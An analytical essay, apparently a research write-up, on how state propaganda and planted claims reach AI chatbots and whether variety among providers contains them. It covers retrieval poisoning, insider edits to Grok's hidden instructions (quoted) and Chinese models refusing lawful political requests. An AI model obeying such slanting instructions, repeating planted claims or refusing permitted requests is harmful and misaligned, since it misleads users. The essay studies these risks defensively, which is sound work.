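The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test in which the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, in English, Estonian and Russian. Some questions were neutral, some contained a false assumption, and others tried to provoke the model into producing propaganda. The models had no access to web search, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, so the results reflect their training.

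Anthropic's models scored highest, followed by Nvidia's and Alibaba's, while Mistral's were in the bottom third. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) puts Google's best model at 82 and its newer Gemini 3.5 Flash at 73, about the same as Anthropic models from nearly two years earlier. The judge was an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, which is a concern because Goel's team found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Disinformation experts checked the judge's scoring, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

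Gemini 3.5 Flash and several models with published weights scored much lower in Russian than in English. NewsGuard found a similar difference with pro-China falsehoods, which the chatbots it tested repeated 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Tests in English may therefore underestimate how many providers repeat a falsehood to people who ask in the language of the government that spread it.

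Chinese companies' chatbots did worse on these claims. In August 2026, NewsGuard tested seven of them on ten pro-China falsehoods, and they failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). In an earlier NewsGuard audit, five Chinese chatbots failed 60% of the time. These companies answer to the government that promotes the claims, so the failures may reflect government control of the providers as well as planted text.

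Studies that count citations give more alarming numbers. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, found that 57% of chatbot responses about global conflicts cited state-aligned media. FDD (2026) says it counted citations because they are easier to measure than bias. But a chatbot may cite a state news agency to report what that government claims, and Copilot's results in 2025 show that citations can be a poor guide to whether the answers are right.

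The largest and most reassuring study is *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), by Greene and Shapiro of Princeton University. They built a system that automatically writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, then put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. They report that fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives when the questions were about those narratives, and an even smaller share did when the questions were ordinary ones about Ukraine.

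They attribute the higher figures in earlier work mainly to small sets of questions. The abstract of *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026) also says that earlier studies chose their questions by opaque methods and did not account for variation in the models' answers. Part of the difference comes from what each study measures. NewsGuard looks for specific stories known to be false, often recent and obscure, while an automated sample includes many well-known arguments that reliable sources have already answered. A model can have a low average failure rate across thousands of questions and still fail often on the few that a manipulator cares about most.

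No model did best on everything. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin perspectives it presented, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. (Gemini's result doesn't hold for every set of questions and sites. In July, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) listed it among the chatbots that researchers had found citing such an outlet.) These different strengths suggest that comparing several chatbots could help, but they are differences in averages, and all five models could still fail on the same questions.

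### How often do all of them fail on the same claim?

For containment and detection, the most important figure is the share of planted claims that every provider repeats. None of these studies reports it, and an average failure rate barely constrains it, as NPR's test illustrates. Six chatbots answering 30 questions give 180 answers, and if a quarter of those fail, there are 45 failures. These could be spread so that no more than two chatbots fail on any question, or concentrated so that all six fail on seven questions, with only three failures across the rest.

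The table shows how wide the range is for three of the studies. It assumes that every chatbot in a study has that study's average failure rate. For Greene and Shapiro, it uses their upper limit of 10%. The common-cause column uses the earlier model in which all the chatbots give the same answer 40% of the time. The 40% matches the average correlation of about 0.4 that Kohli measured between AI judges on a different kind of task.

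| Study | Chatbots | Average failure rate | All fail, if independent | All fail, common cause | All fail, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 33% | 0.002% | 13% | 33% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 6 | 25% | 0.02% | 10% | 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 5 | 10% | 0.001% | 4% | 10% |

If five models each fail on 10% of 6,000 questions and their failures are independent, there is almost certainly no question on which all five fail. With the common cause, all five fail together on about 240 questions, and someone who compared their answers would have no warning on any of them. The true number could be well below 240, because a correlation of 0.4 can also arise in ways that make unanimous failure much rarer.

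The test by Alyukov and colleagues allows a partial count. In Manchester, all ten answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini and ChatGPT. In Bern, all eleven came from Gemini, Copilot and Grok. So at most two of the four chatbots failed on the same question in Manchester, and at most three in Bern, even though each had four chances to get every question wrong. Alyukov and colleagues do mention that several chatbots supported falsehoods in response to the same questions.

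That is encouraging, but 13 questions are too few to show how often all the models fail together. Even if they were a random sample, finding no unanimous failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. They also came from a single propaganda effort, and the models are now more than a year old. Bixonimania shows that every chatbot named in a report can fail on the same claim. But journalists are more likely to write about a hoax that several chatbots repeat than about one that none repeat, so such cases don't show how often this happens.

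Greene and Shapiro's study comes closest to having the data for a proper estimate. If they put each question to all five models, as the number of responses suggests, they could count how often all five agreed with the same Kremlin narrative. A useful count would group the questions about each narrative, since a model may reject a claim in one wording and accept it in another. It would also report new and obscure claims separately, because chatbots have the least other evidence about them.

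## What if the manipulator controls a provider?

Someone inside a provider can change its chatbot directly, while an outsider who plants a web page depends on chatbots finding it and relying on it. The best-documented cases come from xAI, Elon Musk's company, where changes to Grok's hidden instructions preceded slanted or extreme answers in February, May and July 2025.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

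The February change instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users discovered this by asking Grok. Euronews (2025) describes a conversation in which someone asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and share the instructions behind its answer. Grok called Musk "a notable contender" and disclosed the instruction. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the change was made, without asking anyone, by an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction, and Grok was soon naming Musk as the biggest spreader.

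On May 14, 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics. Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, grew up in South Africa and had accused some of its leaders of pushing for such a genocide. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that whoever made the change had got round its review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and published the instructions.

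The next change was visible in those published instructions. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI removed the line a few days later, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It later apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok echo extremist posts on X, rather than a rogue employee as it had before.

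Variety among providers limited all three changes to Grok, because xAI's instructions don't reach ChatGPT or Claude. It seems to have helped little with detection. Anyone could see that an answer about baseball shouldn't turn to South Africa, and the February instruction came to light through Grok's own output. Comparison with a rival's answer would have been most useful in February, since a reply that leaves out certain sources about two people can look normal.

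These are also only the cases that people caught. Hidden instructions are clumsy, partly because models don't follow them precisely. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk's views, including on immigration. An owner who slanted the training data or the rewards in post-training might avoid absurd replies and would leave no instruction for users to find.

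Changes to retrieval are also hard to interpret from outside. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) quotes figures from a citation-tracking company showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from an average of 3.8% to about 0.5% within days in August 2026. The paper doesn't suggest that anyone at OpenAI was manipulating answers, and the cause may have been a routine technical change. But outsiders would see the same kind of drop if an owner removed an embarrassing source.

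### How Chinese and American models answer questions about China

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4o never did.

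Users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere, but some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models tested for accuracy.

Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese models do worse simply because censors had already removed much of the relevant text from the Chinese web, since language should then matter a great deal. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Pan and Xu consider government rules an important likely cause but note that a comparison of this kind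 can't prove it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

| Models developed in | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in an invented place |
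|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the difference between the columns, because everything else in the request stayed the same. The Chinese models also seemed more sensitive to organising than to criticism. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 42% of requests to criticise it without mobilising anyone. A simpler comparison of overall refusal rates on political and non-political requests was inconclusive, because the gap between the two countries' models could have been due to chance.

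American models therefore offered a clear but incomplete contrast, since they too refused more often when the request concerned China. These were requests for help rather than questions of fact. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing collective knowledge. It tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests involving them, compared with 70% for harmless claims.

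The contrast is harder to see when a model changes the emphasis instead of refusing, because someone who gets a fluent, one-sided answer has little reason to ask a second chatbot. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for instance by directing the user to official channels. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. It found framing that matched the Chinese state's position in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones, while refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese.

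A rival provider's better answer limits the problem only for users who can reach it. Many of the people most affected can't easily do so, because China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

Models from outside China show such patterns too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked about political figures in Russian. Some of the refusals in the study only meant that the model didn't recognise the person.

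### Grokipedia in other companies' answers

An owner's influence can also reach rival products. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model writes and edits, as an alternative to Wikipedia. According to Trinity College Dublin, a comparison of nearly 18,000 Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's found that many were very similar, but a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning.

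*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version seemed to have a more conservative author for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half the Democrats. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed, and this effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The slant does not simply favour one party, because Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians were further left than Wikipedia's and those of the most conservative were further right. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no extra help.

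The comparison doesn't show that Musk ordered a partisan slant, and an author's apparent leaning doesn't measure accuracy. But researchers could see the difference only because Wikipedia covers the same people independently.

Other companies' chatbots then began citing Grokipedia. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes Guardian tests in which ChatGPT cited it for claims about Iran's government and about Richard Evans, a British historian who was an expert witness in a libel case brought by a Holocaust denier. Claude has also used Grokipedia content in its answers, according to Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*.

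The search-marketing company Ahrefs gave The Verge counts for several tools, which TechYes' *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia* reproduces:

| Tool | Answers citing Grokipedia | Prompts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | about 8,600 | 9.5 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 7,700 | 14 million | 1 in 1,800 |
| Google's AI Overviews | 567 | 120 million | 1 in 210,000 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 14 million | 1 in 7 million |

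ChatGPT cited Grokipedia more than any of these did, but another tracking company put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations at only 0.01–0.02%, Storyboard18 reports. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), published for Ahrefs, found that AI tools cited Wikipedia 70 times as often as Grokipedia. The leak is therefore small on average and very uneven between tools. As with the Pravda network, it would matter most on narrow subjects. A citation alone doesn't show that an answer was wrong.

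A provider that relies on a rival's encyclopedia also relies on the rival to correct it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages and found no decision on any suggested edit since late April. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, and the article on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's stock-market launch in June. Monakhova, writing for the Russian site RB.RU, reported by the end of September that updates had resumed. For about five months, then, an error in Grokipedia could reach users of several chatbots while readers had no working way to get it corrected.

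The owner of one AI company can try to manipulate other companies' AI systems as an outsider would, by publishing pages for them to retrieve. Those companies can ignore the pages, but if their systems use them, users may never learn where a claim came from.

### Why it costs more to silence many outlets

Economists have studied a similar problem in newspapers and television. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government that wants to hide bad news about itself and can pay media outlets to keep quiet. An outlet that publishes the news gains audience and therefore revenue, but it shares that gain with any other outlets that publish the same news.

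Suppose a scandal is worth $10 million in extra revenue. If five outlets publish it, each earns $2 million. But if four agree to keep quiet, the fifth could publish alone and earn the whole $10 million, so the ruler has to offer it that much. The same is true of each of the others, so silencing all five costs $50 million, even though they would earn only $10 million between them if they all published.

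| Independent outlets | Revenue each if all publish | Bribe each | Total cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $3.3 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| 5 | $2 million | $10 million | $50 million |

If staying in power is worth $35 million to the ruler, the ruler can afford to silence three outlets but not four. Outlets with the same owner count as one, so if one person owns three of five newspapers, the ruler has only three people to pay. Bribes that are harder to hide cost more, which helps the public. If half of each payment goes toward hiding it, silencing an outlet costs $20 million and the ruler can afford to silence only one.

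The argument applies only partly to chatbots. A newspaper with an exclusive story can put it on the front page and win readers. If only one chatbot answers honestly, each user sees the answer privately and may not know that other providers are hiding anything. The chatbot's owner therefore gains little from refusing a bribe and might accept a much smaller one than a newspaper would. The bribe needed would rise if journalists regularly compared chatbots and publicised the differences.

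The model also applies only to a manipulator who wants to hide a fact from everyone. Having more providers does not make it harder to mislead only the users of one popular provider.

### The bribes in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, bribed politicians, judges and the media. He had people sign receipts and filmed many of the meetings, so the case offers an unusually direct test. *How to Subvert Democracy* (John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, 2004) uses this evidence to compare what he paid.

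The owner of a television channel typically received about a hundred times as much in bribes as a politician. One channel got about $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the bribed opposition politicians together. McMillan and Zoido infer that Montesinos regarded television as the strongest check on the government.

The difference in price fits Besley and Prat's reasoning. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so if one legislator asked for too much, he could approach another. But he needed every major channel, because any one could broadcast what the rest were hiding, so each owner could demand a high price.

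He didn't always pay, however. When Baruch Ivcher's channel broadcast damaging reports in 1997, the government stripped the Israeli-born Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning television stations, so he lost control of the channel, and the new management cooperated. Coercion can be much cheaper than the bribes in the model.

Montesinos also left some outlets alone, including several newspapers and Canal N, a cable channel with few subscribers. In September 2000, Canal N broadcast a video of him bribing a member of Congress. Other channels then showed it, and Fujimori's government fell within about two months.

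A small independent outlet can therefore matter far more than the size of its audience suggests. But Canal N had a video that was hard to dismiss, and larger channels spread it. A minor chatbot that disagrees with the major ones usually has no such proof, and people may assume its answer is a mistake. Peru is also only one case, and it became famous because the cover-up failed.

### When competition gives people what they already believe

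Besley and Prat assume that audiences reward the truth. If people prefer to hear that they are right, competition may not remove bias.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2006) shows that news sources can slant their reports toward what readers believe even when readers want accurate news. Suppose half of all sources are always right and the rest are right 60% of the time. A reader who is 90% sure of a claim sees a new source deny it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is one of those that are always right drops from 50% to 19%. If the source agrees instead, that probability rises to 61%. A weak source that wants to look reliable therefore has a reason to repeat what its readers already believe.

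The incentive changes if readers later learn the truth. If the claim turns out to be false, the source that denied it has a 62.5% chance of being good, and a source that confirmed it has no chance. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that competition can reduce bias because other outlets make errors more likely to be exposed. This works better for election results or the weather than for claims people rarely get to check, such as whether a sweetener causes slow kidney damage.

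In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer instead assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. If everyone has the same prejudice, a second newspaper lowers the price of news but leaves the slant in place. If readers are divided, each newspaper caters to one side and may become more extreme than its readers to set itself apart. A careful person who reads both can correct for the opposite slants, but most people buy only the one they like. Chatbot companies would face the same temptation to slant their answers if users chose chatbots that confirmed their beliefs.

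In a later article, *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (2008), Gentzkow and Shapiro distinguish between bias that comes from owners or governments and bias that readers demand. They consider competition a much more dependable remedy for the first kind. A slanted Grok should therefore lose some users to its rivals if people notice the slant and dislike it. If they like it, more companies may only produce more kinds of slant.

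### Many companies under one government

By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to CEIAS, a Slovak research institute. In Besley and Prat's model, silencing that many independent outlets would be prohibitively expensive. But the Chinese government doesn't have to pay them. If publishing the $10 million scandal meant losing a licence worth $50 million, every outlet would keep quiet without being paid, and adding outlets would barely raise the cost of silencing them all.

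China's AI rules, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and the regulator audits their answers to sensitive questions. Pan and Xu describe a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their filters. One regulator could therefore influence both the training data and the answers of competing firms.

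Companies under the same government still differ in how often their models refuse to answer. Among the four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM refused at most about 10% of the time, one-sixth as often as BaiChuan, so the four can't all have refused the same question more often than that. But the version of ChatGLM tested predated the rules, and a model that doesn't refuse may still give a false or incomplete answer.

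The United States has put milder pressure on several providers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. The order covers federal purchases, not the chatbots that the public uses, and doesn't require approval before release. Companies can show compliance by disclosing their models' instructions or evaluations.

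But the same customer was important to many leading providers. That summer, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If keeping a separate version for the government is expensive, a company may prefer to adjust the model that everyone uses. The order's stated aims of accuracy and neutrality are reasonable. The risk is that one administration decides what counts as neutral for all its suppliers at once. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the order changed public chatbots, because companies keep revising them for other reasons.

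Estimates of protection against governments should count legal and political settings as well as companies. Suppose each government independently has a 10% chance of making every provider under its control hide a certain fact. If twelve companies are all in one country, there is a 10% chance that none of them will reveal it. If they are spread over two countries, the chance falls to 1%, and over three, to 0.1%. Adding a thirteenth company in a country that already has one does not lower the chance further.

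Current tests include less national variety than they seem to. The six chatbots in NPR's propaganda test all come from American companies. That is not as bad as six companies under Chinese rules, because American firms can challenge the government in court and journalists can report the dispute, which helps companies in the same country keep some independence from one another. Rival governments rarely want to hide the same fact, so comparing a Chinese model with an American one may work better than the example suggests on subjects where the two states disagree.

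Legal borders don't fully separate the models, however. A company abroad that builds on a Chinese model may import restrictions stored in its weights. Chinese state media can also enter the training data of foreign models, so a user who switches from a Chinese chatbot to an American one avoids the Chinese regulator but may still be exposed to state messaging. CSMaP's researchers found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set, closely matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that removed those sites would miss most of them. The researchers also found that, across 37 countries, commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press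 freedom.

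## Can a manipulator take advantage of variety?

Differences between providers can help a manipulator as well as hinder one. Someone who controls none of the companies can still look for a chatbot that already gives the answer they want and send people to it. They can also plant a claim on a single web page and, if several chatbots repeat it, cite them as if each had confirmed it independently.

### Reaching everyone or reaching anyone

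Suppose five providers have equal audiences, each person uses one provider, and each provider has a 20% chance of repeating a planted claim. Some tests have found higher rates. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

As in the earlier example with a 40% chance, the average share of users who get the falsehood is the same whether the five providers err independently or all run one model. Here it is 20%. But independence cuts the chance that every user gets it from 20% to 0.032% (0.2⁵) and raises the chance that at least some do from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

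In practice, providers' audiences differ greatly in size. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of web traffic to put ChatGPT at 56.6% of worldwide visits to seven chatbots in October, Gemini at 24.7%, Claude at 11.7%, DeepSeek at 3.5% and Grok at 1.9%. The table rounds these five to 57, 25, 12, 4 and 2% so that they add up to 100. Its last two columns use the earlier common-cause model, in which all the providers give the same answer 40% of the time.

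| Chance that the claim reaches | One shared model | Five equal, independent | Five unequal, independent | Five equal, common cause | Five unequal, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one audience | 20% | 67% | 67% | 48% | 48% |
| More than half of users | 20% | 5.8% | 20% | 11.5% | 20% |
| At least 80% of users | 20% | 0.7% | 4% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Everyone | 20% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

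Because ChatGPT has more than half the audience, the chance that a falsehood reaches most users is 20%, the same as if every company ran the same model. Smaller competitors do make it much less likely that the falsehood reaches nearly everyone. A common measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. By that measure, the seven chatbots Momentic tracks were equivalent to 1.7 providers of equal size in February 2025 and 2.5 in October 2026.

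Variety among providers makes manipulation harder for someone who must influence all of them, such as a government trying to hide a scandal that one honest chatbot could reveal. It helps a manipulator who needs to influence only one. A food company that wants one quotable answer about a rival's sweetener has a 20% chance of getting it from a single shared model, but a 67% chance of getting it from at least one of five independent providers. A fraudster who earns the same amount from each victim makes as much on average in either case, but variety makes the income steadier.

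A manipulator who needs only one provider to repeat a claim also benefits if some providers are easier to mislead than others. Suppose one provider repeats planted claims 60% of the time and four do so 10% of the time. The average is 20%, the same as if all five did so 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one repeats a given claim rises from 67% to 74%. The manipulator can then send people to the provider that is easiest to mislead.

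Repeated attempts make it more likely that a false claim will spread to every provider. Suppose a manipulator makes ten independent attempts on five providers, and any provider that starts repeating the claim never corrects itself. After the tenth attempt, each provider has an 89% chance of repeating the claim, and there is a 57% chance that all five do. If providers instead corrected every falsehood before the next attempt, the chance that any of the ten attempts would reach all five at once would be about 0.3%. Containing a false claim therefore depends on how fast providers correct errors as well as on how much they differ.

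### How many people use more than one chatbot?

Estimates of ChatGPT's lead depend heavily on the measure used. Momentic counts website visits, which leaves out phone apps, Meta AI and the main Chinese chatbots other than DeepSeek. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) gives shares of users estimated by Sensor Tower, a market research company. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a count of both website visits and app sessions.

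| What the estimate counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Users, end of May 2026 (PYMNTS) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website and app sessions, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

The share of users is the best guide to how many people a falsehood could reach, because someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times counts as twenty sessions but one user. All three estimates leave out AI Overviews, which appear on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026).

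A provider with a small worldwide share can also be valuable to a manipulator who targets one country. DeepSeek has 1.0% of visits in the United States, but Momentic puts its share at 32.1% in Russia. Influence over DeepSeek would be far more useful to someone trying to mislead Russians than its worldwide share suggests.

Few people regularly use several chatbots. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counted the chatbot apps that Americans opened at least five times in a month. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of users had one, 11% had two and 3% had three or more. Apptopia had earlier counted apps opened even once, and found that about 20% of users had at least two.

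Many more people have tried a second chatbot. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) and a companion chart, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, report the same survey, in which the shares of adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, the average user has used at least two. Similarweb figures quoted by Salience (2026), a marketing agency, put ChatGPT's worldwide users at 494 million, Gemini's at 310 million and Claude's at 86 million, but only 29 million people use all three.

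A person can use two chatbots without comparing their answers. Someone who writes emails with Claude and looks up health questions on ChatGPT gets only one answer about the sweetener. If that person asked both, and each independently had a 20% chance of repeating the false claim, there would be a 32% chance that they disagreed and a 4% chance that both repeated it. But a person who believes any alarming claim from either chatbot would be worse off asking two, because the chance of hearing the false claim would rise from 20% to 36%.

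### Two fact-checkers on X

X users can ask Grok or Perplexity to fact-check a post by tagging the chatbot's account in a reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests made to the two bots between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

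The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Anyone could have got either verdict on those posts by choosing the right bot. Posts that people asked both bots about may have been unusually contentious, so opposite verdicts could be less common on posts in general.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree too. Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's API did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

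*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a later version of the study, covers 1,555,275 requests. In this version, the gap between Grok and professional fact-checkers almost disappeared. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

Wack and Warren found more agreement between the two companies' models in their own sample, from early 2026. Where Perplexity's model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Agreement was higher because the comparison left out posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict. Even so, on roughly one in six of the remaining posts, a person could have got the opposite answer by asking the other company's model.

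The people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. A falsehood that only Grok repeated would therefore have reached a disproportionately Republican group. Someone trying to mislead supporters of one party may need to manipulate only the provider those supporters trust, even if that provider is small.

Renault and colleagues then showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a survey experiment. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew which AI had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to those from Grok, though not to those from Perplexity.

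### Backing the provider that already agrees

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), by the philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, models how a company can mislead a field even when no researcher fakes a result or changes their mind for money. In the model, researchers test the same treatment by different methods, some of which happen to favour it. A company funds the researchers who use those methods, which lets them run more studies. The field also rewards productive researchers, so newcomers tend to take up the methods that attract funding. The community can then reach the wrong conclusion about the treatment.

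Suppose ten researchers each run one study a year, and two of them use a method that wrongly favours a drug. Their studies make up 20% of the evidence. If a company pays those two to run ten studies each, their share rises to 71% (20 of 28).

Holman and Bruner's historical case concerns drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular, and companies funded that work. In a large trial reported in 1989, patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make this kind of bias worse if it goes to the most productive researchers, because company money may have made them productive.

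The same strategy could work with chatbots, although this is an inference from a model of researchers. The food company could ask every chatbot about its rival's sweetener and find one that already describes it as risky. It could then advertise on that chatbot, buy dietitians subscriptions to it, or build it into a shopping app. The provider would gain users and revenue without changing an answer, and might never learn why. Other providers might then copy the successful chatbot, perhaps by distillation.

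Variety lets a company that dislikes one provider's answer back another provider. This would be expensive, though, because a subsidy for a chatbot has to change which product people use, whereas money in the model goes directly into producing more evidence. One company's advertising budget could hardly change the worldwide market, but it might be enough to decide which product a hospital chain or school system adopts.

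### Sharing only the convenient answers

James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner describe a method that needs fewer resources in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In their model, a new treatment is better than an old one, and scientists run experiments to find out whether it is. The scientists share all their results with one another. Policymakers do no experiments and rely on what they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results that favor the old treatment. The scientists usually discover the truth, but the policymakers can become confident that the old treatment is better. Every result they hear is real, and they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, but they treat the propagandist's selection as if it were complete.

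The propagandist does best when there are many small studies to choose from. Suppose the new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one 50%. If 1,000 patients take the new treatment in 100 studies of ten, fewer than half the patients will recover in about 17 of the studies, just by chance. If the same 1,000 patients take part in ten studies of 100, the propagandist will usually have no such study to share.

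Chatbot answers can be cherry-picked like small studies, since anyone can get another one in seconds. Someone who wants support for a false claim can ask several chatbots about it in several wordings and post a screenshot of the one answer that confirms it. In the requests on X that Wack and Warren examined, Grok typically took 59 seconds to answer, and it rated 51.4% of the posts it judged true or false as true. Professional fact-checkers rate only about 8% of the claims they check as true, because they mostly choose claims that look false. Someone who wants a "true" verdict is therefore much more likely to get one from a chatbot than from a fact-checker.

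The effect of selective sharing depends on how many people see the chosen answer. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that the chatbot's replies typically reached small audiences. The promoter would therefore have to supply the audience, as the propagandist does in the model.

Weatherall and colleagues also show that journalists can unintentionally help a propagandist. If they try to be fair by reporting an equal number of results from each side, they give readers a distorted picture of the evidence. The same could happen with chatbots, though this is again an inference. If chatbots split four to one on a claim, a journalist who quoted one from each side would make the split look even.

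### One planted page, several confirmations

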